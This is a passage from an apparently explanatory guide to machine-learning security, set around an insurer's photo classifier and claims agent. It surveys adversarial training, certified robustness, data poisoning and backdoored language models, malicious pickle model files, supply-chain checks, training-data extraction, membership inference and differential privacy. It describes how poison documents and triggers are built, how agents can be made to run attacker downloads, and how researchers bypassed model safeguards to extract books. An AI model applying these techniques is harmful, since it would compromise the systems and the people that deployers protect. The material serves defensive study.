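The repeated attacks add a lot of computation to training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a ten-step attack multiplies the computation needed for each round by nine. Their best model also used 300 million synthetic images, while the original dataset, CIFAR-10, has only 60,000.

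Developers can save computation by training a model on a one-step attack, but the model may learn to resist that attack and no stronger ones. In an experiment from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained this way correctly classified 84.89% of unaltered pictures but none under a stronger set of attacks. Improved one-step methods classified about 42% correctly under the same attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that fails in about half its runs and adds a safeguard that prevented failure in all four runs tested on CIFAR-10. A multi-step method still did better but took several times as much computation.

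Hardened models also make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models with undefended ones. Where the accuracy of an undefended model of exactly the same design was available, the hardened model was on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark. Developers rarely publish this comparison, so a buyer who sees "84% accurate" can't tell whether hardening lowered accuracy by two points or ten.

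### The best published results

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests hardened image classifiers with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. It measures robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when any of the attacks can alter them within a set limit. Its most popular test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten classes, and lets the attacks change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary model in the same ranking classifies 94.78% of unaltered photos correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones.

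*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported the best robust accuracy on that test, 75.28%, in June 2024. It was still the highest in Bunzel's July 2026 survey. The method takes a network that has already been adversarially trained and replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which removes many of the small variations an attack relies on. It also leads on two harder collections, CIFAR-100 with 100 classes and ImageNet with 1,000.

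| Benchmark | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy on unaltered photos | Robust accuracy | Best undefended model on unaltered photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

Bunzel found no models later than 2024 on the leaderboard, which may partly explain why the record lasted two years. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) reports further gains from adding a new final stage to leading models. Because that stage disrupts standard gradient attacks, Wang devised a separate test, so the results aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

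All these figures are upper limits, as Salvatore and colleagues explain, because a stronger attack might find harmful changes that AutoAttack missed. They also apply only to the stated budget. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network's robust accuracy fell from 46.95% at a budget of 8/255 to 11.48% at 32/255.

A fraudster with a copy of the model can also choose which photo to send. If the model is 75% robust and the fraudster prepares five photos, each with an independent 25% chance of fooling it, the chance that at least one works is about 76%.

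Larger models and more data probably won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their training results and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take 25,000 top-end processors about 3,000 years. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures, because some of the changes altered what the picture appeared to show. Keeping the original label on those pictures would count as correct on the benchmark, even though human viewers would disagree with it.

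### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee for an individual input. The operator makes many copies of a photo, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small deliberate change has little effect on that vote because the noise is much larger.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the vote can withstand. The certified radius is:

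R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB is the probability that it gets the second most common. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

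An attacker's change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The proof considers the worst possible classifier that gives answer A to 99% of the original cloud. This classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the shift. The center of the original cloud is 2.33 standard deviations from that boundary, so answer A keeps its majority until the shift reaches 2.33σ, which is again about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

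The radius is a straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. Cohen and colleagues illustrate a radius of 1.0 as changing one pixel by the full 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. An attacker who spread a radius of 1.16 evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 photo could change each one by less than one level, so this certificate wouldn't cover the ImageNet benchmark's budget of 4 levels per value. Even on the tiny CIFAR-10 photos, a change of 8 levels to every value has a length of about 1.74.

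Stronger noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 1.0 was right on 57% of unaltered photos and could certify 37%. For a radius of 3.0, those figures fell to 44% and 12%. Because the operator can only estimate pA from a sample, the radius also has a practical limit, which *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) puts at about 4σ. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same answer, the operator could be 99.9% confident only that pA was at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Sampling also gives each certificate a small, known chance of error, and producing one can mean running the model thousands of times on one photo.

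### What the certificate does not cover

A small rotation shifts edges throughout a picture. If it changed 3,000 of the 150,528 values by a tenth of their range, the distance would be about 5.5, far beyond a radius of 1.16. A sticker or a new object in the scene is usually well outside that radius too. Researchers have developed versions for other shapes of change, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes one that allows more change in some directions than in others. An operator would still have to describe the permitted changes mathematically, which is difficult when they include any object a fraudster might put on the bonnet.

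The certificate guarantees a stable answer, which may be wrong. If the smoothed classifier mistakes a doctored photo for a genuine one, it can certify that mistake. The certificate also doesn't account for small changes that alter a photo's meaning. Changing one digit on a number plate might take very few pixels but turn the photo into evidence about a different car, and the insurer would then want the answer to change. Nor does the certificate help when a claimant submits an unaltered photo of someone else's damaged car.

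### Choosing a defence for the photo classifier

Suppose all ten frauds that succeed in an average month, costing €5,000 in total, depend on getting a photo past the classifier. A defence that halves the success rate saves €2,500 a month, so on these figures the insurer should pay no more than that for it.

Hardening the classifier may make it wrongly flag more honest claims. If each false alarm takes €5 of staff time to clear, €2,500 covers 500 extra ones, or about 5% of the 9,950 honest claims. According to Bunzel, hardened ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than undefended models of the same design. A similar increase in false alarms would cost the insurer about €4,200 a month, plus the cost of training. A classifier with only two possible answers may lose less accuracy than one with 1,000, so the insurer should measure the loss on its own photos.

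Hardening also does little against cropped or reused photos, which are the more likely tricks while the weights remain private. It is worth considering if the weights leak, if investigators find pixel-level tampering, or if the insurer built its classifier on a public network. In the last case, the insurer could save much of the training cost by starting from a hardened network from RobustBench, then check that the network was still robust after being adjusted to claim photos.

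The insurer could check each photo against other evidence by comparing it with photos from earlier claims, checking the damage against the garage's records or asking for another picture from a different angle. These checks can catch a reused photo or staged damage, which no limit on pixel changes would prevent. Running a second neural network on the same file provides weaker evidence because an attack on one network often also works on another.

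If a check stops half of the successful frauds, the insurer can afford 25 cents for each of its 10,000 claims. An automatic search for duplicate photos could plausibly cost less than that, so it is the best place to start. A check that costs €1 is worthwhile only if the insurer can limit it to 2,500 claims that include nearly all the fraud.

**Human review of costly claims.** Changes too faint to see won't fool a human reviewer, but a skilful fake may. Staff already approve every payment above €500, but they may not examine the photos closely. On the figures above, ten of the 10,000 claims are successful frauds. If fraud is equally common in claims of every size and a careful examination costs €5, reviewing a claim pays for itself only above €5,000, even if the reviewer catches every fake.

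The threshold is much lower when something else already looks wrong. If one in 20 claims is fraudulent when the photo and the garage's records disagree, it is worth spending €5 to examine any such claim above €100.

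## Checking training data, models and components from outside

Defences against altered inputs depend on the model having learned what its developer intended. A poisoning attack alters the training data, or the model itself, so that the finished model misbehaves. ETSI reserves the term "data poisoning" for malicious data in training sets, but an attacker who edits the model's weights directly can get the same result. The insurer is exposed to both, because it may retrain its classifier on photos from claimants and it built its agent on a model that strangers trained.

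### What poisoning can do

The crudest aim is to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with a growing corrupted share. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds ordinary text predictable and rises as the model gets worse. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

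Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If the damage grew smoothly from a well-trained starting point, a would be 2, and removing nine-tenths of the poison would remove 99% of the damage. The measured values of a weren't whole numbers. The paper suggests this is because real data contains rare, extreme examples that carry a lot of information, and a training method that gives them full weight also gives poison more influence. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, a can be as low as 0.6 for some kinds of data. Removing nine-tenths of the poison would then leave a quarter of the damage.

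A subtler attacker changes the answers only on chosen cases. For example, a contractor could label every photo from one garage as honest and leave the rest alone. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language models by adding short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When these texts made up 0.1% of the training data, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model.

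A backdoor is harder to notice because the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In an experiment from *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time with the trigger and almost never without it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoored agents that send out private data through their tools. Triggers of two or three words worked over 96% of the time on average, and ordinary requests activated the backdoor in about 0.3% of cases or fewer. Scores on a standard benchmark fell by less than 1%, so a buyer who ran that benchmark would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

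### Where an attacker gets in

Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If an address lapses, anyone can buy it and put different pictures there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, reports that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of roughly 400 million captioned images, costs about $60.

**Purchased data.** A seller may not know where its data came from. *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain* (Herpig, 2020) points out that people often store data before anyone plans to train a model on it. For example, a photo that someone uploaded for friends may later be scraped by a third party and used to train a facial recognition system.

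**User feedback.** Batzolis and colleagues warn that hostile feedback collected from a running system can enter its training data. Suppose the insurer retrains its classifier on every claim and treats paid claims as honest. The ten frauds that succeed each month are then labelled honest in the data, at a rate of one in 1,000. Ten unrelated frauds would probably do little harm. But if one gang put the same sticker in all its photos, the classifier could learn to treat the sticker as a sign of honesty.

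Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than the original training data, and outside contractors often write or label them. A single contractor may supply a large share of the examples.

An attacker who publishes a model for others to download has full control over its weights and doesn't need to tamper with anyone else's data. Batzolis and colleagues cite research in which a model behaved well until someone quantised it, storing its weights less precisely to save memory. They also cite a backdoor that spread when developers merged a compromised model with others by averaging their weights.

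### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments generally assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that share is an enormous amount of text, so larger models seemed harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) challenged that assumption. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens, or fragments of text, per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran each combination of model size, data amount and number of poisoned documents three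 times.

According to Anthropic, the team began each document with up to 1,000 characters of real text, then added the trigger, `<SUDO>`, and 400 to 900 random tokens. The team wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size. The perplexity of the models' output rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of 50 is enough to make text visibly worse. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

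Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The study has important limits. Gibberish is easy to plant and would mostly harm the availability of the insurer's agent. The pretraining experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, and the team didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

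Anthropic also argues that the finding helps attackers less than it seems to, because their main difficulty is getting any text into a training set. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

### Getting the documents in

Graf and colleagues estimated how hard it is to poison training data by posting comments on public websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so getting 250 poisoned documents into the final data would take attempts on about 190,000 pages.

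Most of those attempts would end immediately because the page has no comment section. The attacker would have to post only about 6,300 comments, if a crawler later visited all those pages. Automated tools could easily post that many, although websites' defences against bots would block some comments. The filters also came from a single open project. Developers sometimes have a model rewrite scraped text before training. In the same study, rewriting removed gibberish poison of the kind used in the 250-document study but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in ordinary prose.

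### From gibberish to harmful commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor. Two of them had also worked on the 250-document study, so this is an extension of that work, not an independent replication. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website.

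One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on a target company's machines. With this trigger, the largest agent, which had 4 billion parameters, issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts. It did so for only 10.5% of prompts when the trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks.

The form of the poisoned documents mattered more than the trigger. The successful ones stated the rule as a fact in ordinary text, such as a note about a software update. Documents that showed example conversations with the harmful command achieved only 3.2% with the file-path trigger. A filter that looks for suspicious conversations would therefore miss the stronger attack. An attacker targeting the insurer could choose as the trigger a phrase that its claims already contain, such as the name of a garage chain.

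This attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents. When the team cut the number to 2,500 and used the punctuation trigger, the agent issued the command for 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% for the full amount in the same series of runs. Each result comes from a single run, but together they suggest that 250 documents are enough for a simple backdoor and that getting a model to take a harmful action can require far more.

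The studies also differ on the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues found that the file-path trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest agent to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, removed more of the planted preference from larger models, leaving about 40% of the effect in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest. One possible reason for the difference is that ordinary instruction tuning teaches a model to give balanced comparisons but contains no examples with the backdoor's trigger, so it doesn't correct the backdoor.

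### Model files that run code

Poisoned weights do harm through the model's outputs, but some model files can do harm as soon as someone loads them. Many older model files use pickle, a format built into the Python programming language that stores instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. An instruction can name a function and its inputs, and Python calls that function while loading the file. If an attacker names a function that runs system commands, the attacker's command runs with all the permissions of the person who loaded the file.

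In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face, a large public repository. Loading either one opened a connection through which an outsider could control the computer. The harmful instructions were at the start of a deliberately broken file. Python carries out the instructions as it reads them, so the attack ran before loading failed. The repository's scanner couldn't process the broken file properly and didn't flag it. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the report. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the method than an attack on particular victims.

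Safetensors, a newer format, avoids this problem because it contains no instructions to carry out. The file starts with a list of the name, type, size and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, has also restricted pickle since version 2.6, loading only weights and a short list of approved object types by default.

Neither change makes a whole repository safe. A model may come with separate Python programs that define its structure, and some loading tools will run these if the user agrees. A backdoor in the weights works equally well in any format.

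### Seven checks and what each one proves

1. **Record each source and retrieval date.** The insurer notes where each dataset and model came from, which version it took and when. If a source later turns out to be poisoned, the insurer can find what it took from there. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a web page from different dates and treating newly added comments as riskier. A record proves only what someone wrote down, and Batzolis and colleagues warn that attackers can alter records to disguise poisoned data.

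2. **Compare hashes.** A matching hash proves that the file is identical to the one the publisher hashed. The insurer should get the expected hash from somewhere other than the download page, because anyone who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too. Hashes for the individual pictures in a dataset would also reveal that the new owner of a lapsed web address had swapped them.

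3. **Verify signatures.** The publisher uses a secret key to sign the file's hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone holding the secret key issued this exact file. It doesn't prove that the publisher is honest or that nobody has stolen the key. Many models have no signature, which Batzolis and colleagues attribute to the lack of widely adopted standards.

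4. **Keep a bill of materials.** An AI bill of materials lists the components of a system and their versions, including the base model, datasets and software libraries. When someone discovers a malicious library, the insurer can quickly check whether it uses it. The list proves only what its author declared. Someone can forge it, and a very detailed public list can help attackers plan.

5. **Scan.** One type of scanner looks for code hidden in files, and another looks for signs of a backdoor in the weights or outputs. A clean scan proves only that this scanner found nothing.

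6. **Rerun evaluations.** The insurer tests the model on its own sample claims, using the exact version it will run, since quantising can change a model's behaviour. Good results prove that the model works on those inputs. They can't rule out a backdoor: the poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks at the largest size, while the clean one scored 58.3%.

7. **Keep a known good version.** The insurer stores a model that has passed the other checks, with its settings and test results, so that it can return to it after a bad update. If the backdoor was there from the start, the stored copy contains it too.

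A matching hash, a valid signature and an accurate bill of materials don't show that a model's training data was clean, because a publisher who unknowingly trained on poisoned pages can supply all three.

### How well scanners find backdoors

The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) looks for anomalies and for text that would carry out a harmful action. The one in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changed the weights.

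| Scanner | Backdoored models found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 marked "suspicious" |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, after a correction | All in the test | 0 of 6 |

These are small tests on different models, so they don't show which scanner is best. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 26% chance of flagging none of six clean ones. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* caught every backdoor but also flagged every clean model, so the insurer would learn very little from its warnings.

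*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* shows that a backdoor scanner's good results can depend on the test conditions. The original version wrongly flagged two of the six clean models because their developers had trained them more slowly than the others. Rescaling the weight changes fixed this, but the threshold for one family of models is based on a single clean example. The scanner also needs the weights from before fine-tuning, so it can't find a backdoor that was already in the original model.

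*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind another scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, which has a model generate text without a prompt. If the model has memorised its poisoned examples, the trigger may appear in the output. The test used a model whose backdoor responded to people obsessed with a fictional franchise, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. The approach may therefore work poorly when the trigger is a topic rather than a fixed phrase.

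An organisation that can query a model but not inspect its weights has weaker tools. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed a model's outputs back to it as new inputs and found backdoor triggers in 2.16% of rounds across six models. Repeating the same prompt found them in 0.83%. The rates varied greatly between models, and in one of the six, neither method found any triggers. For a model with a 2.16% chance per round, 100 rounds would find at least one trigger about 89% of the time.

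### Removing a backdoor

The simplest remedy is to train the model further on clean data, but results are mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, alignment on clean preference data disabled the backdoor planted during fine-tuning. The same kind of training barely affected the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining, which worked on 92.0% of prompts before the clean training and 91.3% after.

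*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) examines backdoored models that an attacker releases for others to adapt. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the backdoors most, but some still worked after reinforcement learning. The paper considers two factors in a backdoor's survival: how strongly the released model favours the attacker's output, and whether later training happens to counteract the backdoor. An attacker can increase the first before releasing the model.

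A backdoor is easier to remove when the defender already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a harmless backdoor that made models continue English text in French or German. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly, and disabling certain features suppressed the behaviour. But the features that detected the trigger didn't always control the response, so a defender could disable the wrong ones.

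Blocking the known trigger in incoming text isn't enough either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also set off a backdoor. The insurer is therefore safer replacing a model known to have a backdoor than trying to repair it.

### Accepting or rejecting the insurer's model

Suppose the insurer finds two versions of the model for its agent. The original publisher offers a signed Safetensors file with a matching hash and a bill of materials that describes the training data only as public web text. An unknown account offers a copy "improved for insurance claims", which does slightly better in the insurer's tests but comes as an unsigned pickle file.

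The insurer should reject the copy. Extracting the weights on an isolated computer and saving them in a safer format would remove any hidden code, but the insurer still wouldn't know what the stranger had taught the model. It can get much of the same benefit by fine-tuning the publisher's version on its own emails.

The publisher's version may also contain a backdoor, so the insurer has to decide whether to accept that risk. As a guess, suppose there is a 1% chance that it has one the insurer's attackers can use. A trigger that worked for all 50 attackers would raise the insurer's monthly loss from €5,000 to €25,000. The possible backdoor therefore adds 1% of €20,000, or €200 a month, to the expected loss.

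If a scanner found nine out of ten backdoors, a clean result would reduce the extra loss from about €200 to about €20. But the same scanner might do much worse against backdoors triggered by a topic, in which case the extra loss would stay close to €200. An agent that handles thousands of claims should save far more than €200 in staff time, so on these figures the insurer can accept the model without relying on the scan.

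This holds only while payments over €500 need approval. The calculation also leaves out customer records, and an attacker who sold the trigger could cause far more than 50 hostile claims. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run than to guarantee clean training data. The insurer should accept the model provided its agent's permissions stay limited, and reopen the decision if it changes the model file, gives the agent a new tool or learns that a listed component is malicious.

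## Preventing theft of models and training data

An attacker can take four different things from a machine-learning system, and only the weight files normally require a break-in.

| What the attacker gets | How | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Gets the model to repeat text it memorised, or works backwards from its scores | A model fine-tuned on old emails completes a customer's medical letter |
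| Knowledge that a record was in the training data | Compares the model's output on that record with its output on others | A model trained only on suspected frauds reveals that a named customer was a suspect |
| A copy of the model's behaviour | Collects answers to many queries and trains another model on them | A gang builds a substitute for the photo classifier |
| The weight files | Steals a password, bribes an employee or breaks into a server | An ex-employee sells the classifier |

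The other attacks need only the access that a customer already has. Training leaves information about the data in the weights, the weights determine the outputs, and the insurer sends those outputs to the people it serves. (An agent that obeys hostile instructions can also leak customer records, but those come from a database, and the remedy is to limit what the agent may read and send.)

### Recovering training examples

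Model inversion reconstructs an input from a model's outputs. An attacker can do this to a classifier by starting with a blank picture and repeatedly changing it to raise the score for one class. The result may resemble a particular person if the class is that person's face, but a class such as "dented bumper" will probably produce a blurred mixture that identifies nobody.

Language models can also repeat training text word for word. The probability that a model writes a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.99, the model writes the whole passage about 61% of the time. At 0.5 per token, it would do so about once in a quadrillion attempts.

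Language models are much more likely to reproduce passages that are repeated in their training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) gave Comma, an open language model, the beginnings of passages from its training data. Comma reproduced the next 50 tokens in 0.9% of attempts when the passage occurred once in the data, and in 48.5% when it occurred ten or more times. The second figure comes from only 26 prompts, but it suggests that deleting duplicates is an easy way to reduce this leakage.

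Some apparent memorisation is only good prediction. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested a 32-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia. It correctly completed 7.5% of training passages when the missing part was ten tokens long, but also about 1.8% of comparable passages it had never seen. About 24% of the apparent memorisation was therefore a false positive. They propose comparing each suspect passage with N similar passages from outside the training data:

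p = (1 + number of outside passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 99 outside passages scores as high as the suspect one, p is 1%. A small p is evidence that the model memorised the passage.

Commercial safeguards don't reliably prevent extraction of training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Two refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. In long, nearly exact passages, the researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. These were single runs with different settings, so the figures can't be used to rank the models, and most experiments recovered 10% or less of a book. All four models date from 2025,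 and newer ones may behave differently.

A famous novel is close to the worst case because copies and quotations of it are all over the web. A customer's letter is less exposed if it appears only once in the insurer's fine-tuning data, but it may appear many times if the customer attached it to a dozen emails.

### Working out whether a record was used

Training raises the probability a model assigns to the text it was trained on, and membership inference exploits this. A simple attack measures that probability and classifies any text above a threshold as training data. But stock phrases are probable whether or not the model was trained on them, so a stronger attack also measures the text's probability under a reference model that wasn't trained on it, and uses the difference between the two.

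Researchers judge an attack by its true positive rate, the share of members it correctly identifies, at a fixed false positive rate, the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. They also use the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for an attack that does no better than guessing.

Many early tests of membership inference attacks measured differences between datasets instead of membership, meaning whether a text was in the model's training data. One popular test, WikiMIA, took its members from Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and its non-members from pages on events after the start of 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a classifier on the words in each page and never queried a language model. At a 5% false positive rate, it identified 94.7%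 of the members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. Similarly simple methods beat the published attacks on all eight datasets in the paper.

In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by testing models partway through training. Developers shuffle training data, so the text a model has already seen and the text it will see next come from the same mixture. On this fairer test, none of six published attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5 against models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

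Those attacks used fairly little compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to run a much stronger attack. It did better than random guessing, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 when the target model had been trained on each example once, as is common in large training runs. When they trained a small model twice on half the data, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

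Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest experiment, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, with one randomly chosen document from each pair inserted. The original run used the same data without the insertions, so its model served as a nearly perfect reference, which no real attacker would have. For new documents inserted once, the attack had an AUC of 0.767, but at a 1% false positive rate it identified only 3.8% of them.

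Suppose a blackmailer has 10,000 letters, 20 of which were in the insurer's training data. At those rates, the attack would wrongly flag about 100 letters and correctly flag fewer than one of the 20 on average.

Some records are much easier to identify. In the same experiment, the attack identified 79% of scientific papers inserted eight times, although there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition. With a separate threshold for each type of document, it identified 52% of posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. Banaei and colleagues attribute this to the posts being short and formulaic. Many emails about insurance claims are too.

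A collection gives stronger evidence than one document. With thirteen matched pairs, the chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection was 80%. The pairs must be matched because training also raised the probability the model assigned to scientific papers it had not trained on, and this increase was larger than the extra increase from including a paper in the training data. A publisher that compared its papers with unrelated text could therefore mistake the model's better prediction of text on a subject for proof of copying.

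### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for every set S of possible trained models:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

D is a dataset that includes the record, and D′ is the same dataset without it. The smaller ε is, the harder it is to tell the two cases apart. δ is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails.

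Now let S be all the models for which an attacker would answer "yes, this record was used". The probability on the left is then the attacker's true positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is the false positive rate (FPR):

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can identify at most about 0.27% of members, plus δ. This limit holds for every possible attack. It rises quickly with ε, to about 2% at ε = 3 and more than 100% at ε = 8, where the formula gives no useful limit at that false positive rate.

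The usual method computes a separate gradient for each training example and shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. It then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before adjusting the weights. The limit caps how much one example can contribute, so that the noise can hide whether the example was used.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy, at an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Google tested the model on roughly a million training passages and detected no memorisation, but found some in every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

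The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, but a document could appear in VaultGemma's training data up to seven times. Seven copies of one sequence would raise the guaranteed ε from 2 to 14, which is practically no guarantee. An insurer should therefore apply the limit to everything from one customer, since a customer may send dozens of emails about the same injury.

### The cost in accuracy

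VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, scored 39.1% on a test of choosing sensible endings to passages, compared with 61.0% for Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model trained without it. On trivia questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2% and Gemma 3 1B scored 39.8%. Some of the gap comes from Gemma 3's newer design, but Google says private models perform about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

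Private fine-tuning can also greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a one-billion-parameter Llama model sorted news stories by topic with 90.1% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and 75.3% after private fine-tuning at ε = 3. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 46.2%, where guessing would get about a third right. Loosening the privacy guarantee to ε = 8 raised accuracy by only about two percentage points on each task.

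The insurer would do better to keep sensitive text out of training. Its agent can look up a customer's medical details when it needs them, so there is little reason to train the model on them. Removing names and duplicates from the fine-tuning emails is a much smaller sacrifice than a 15-point fall in accuracy, though it offers no mathematical guarantee.

### Copying a model through queries

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. A linear classifier that returns exact scores is easy to copy. If it has 1,000 features, an attacker can recover the whole model with 1,001 queries. The first input is all zeros, and each of the others sets a different feature to one and the rest to zero. The first score is the classifier's constant term, and subtracting it from each later score gives the weight of the feature that was set to one.

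Attackers usually copy large language models by distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. The copy can acquire some of the original's abilities at a fraction of the cost, though it doesn't have the original's weights. Developers also use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

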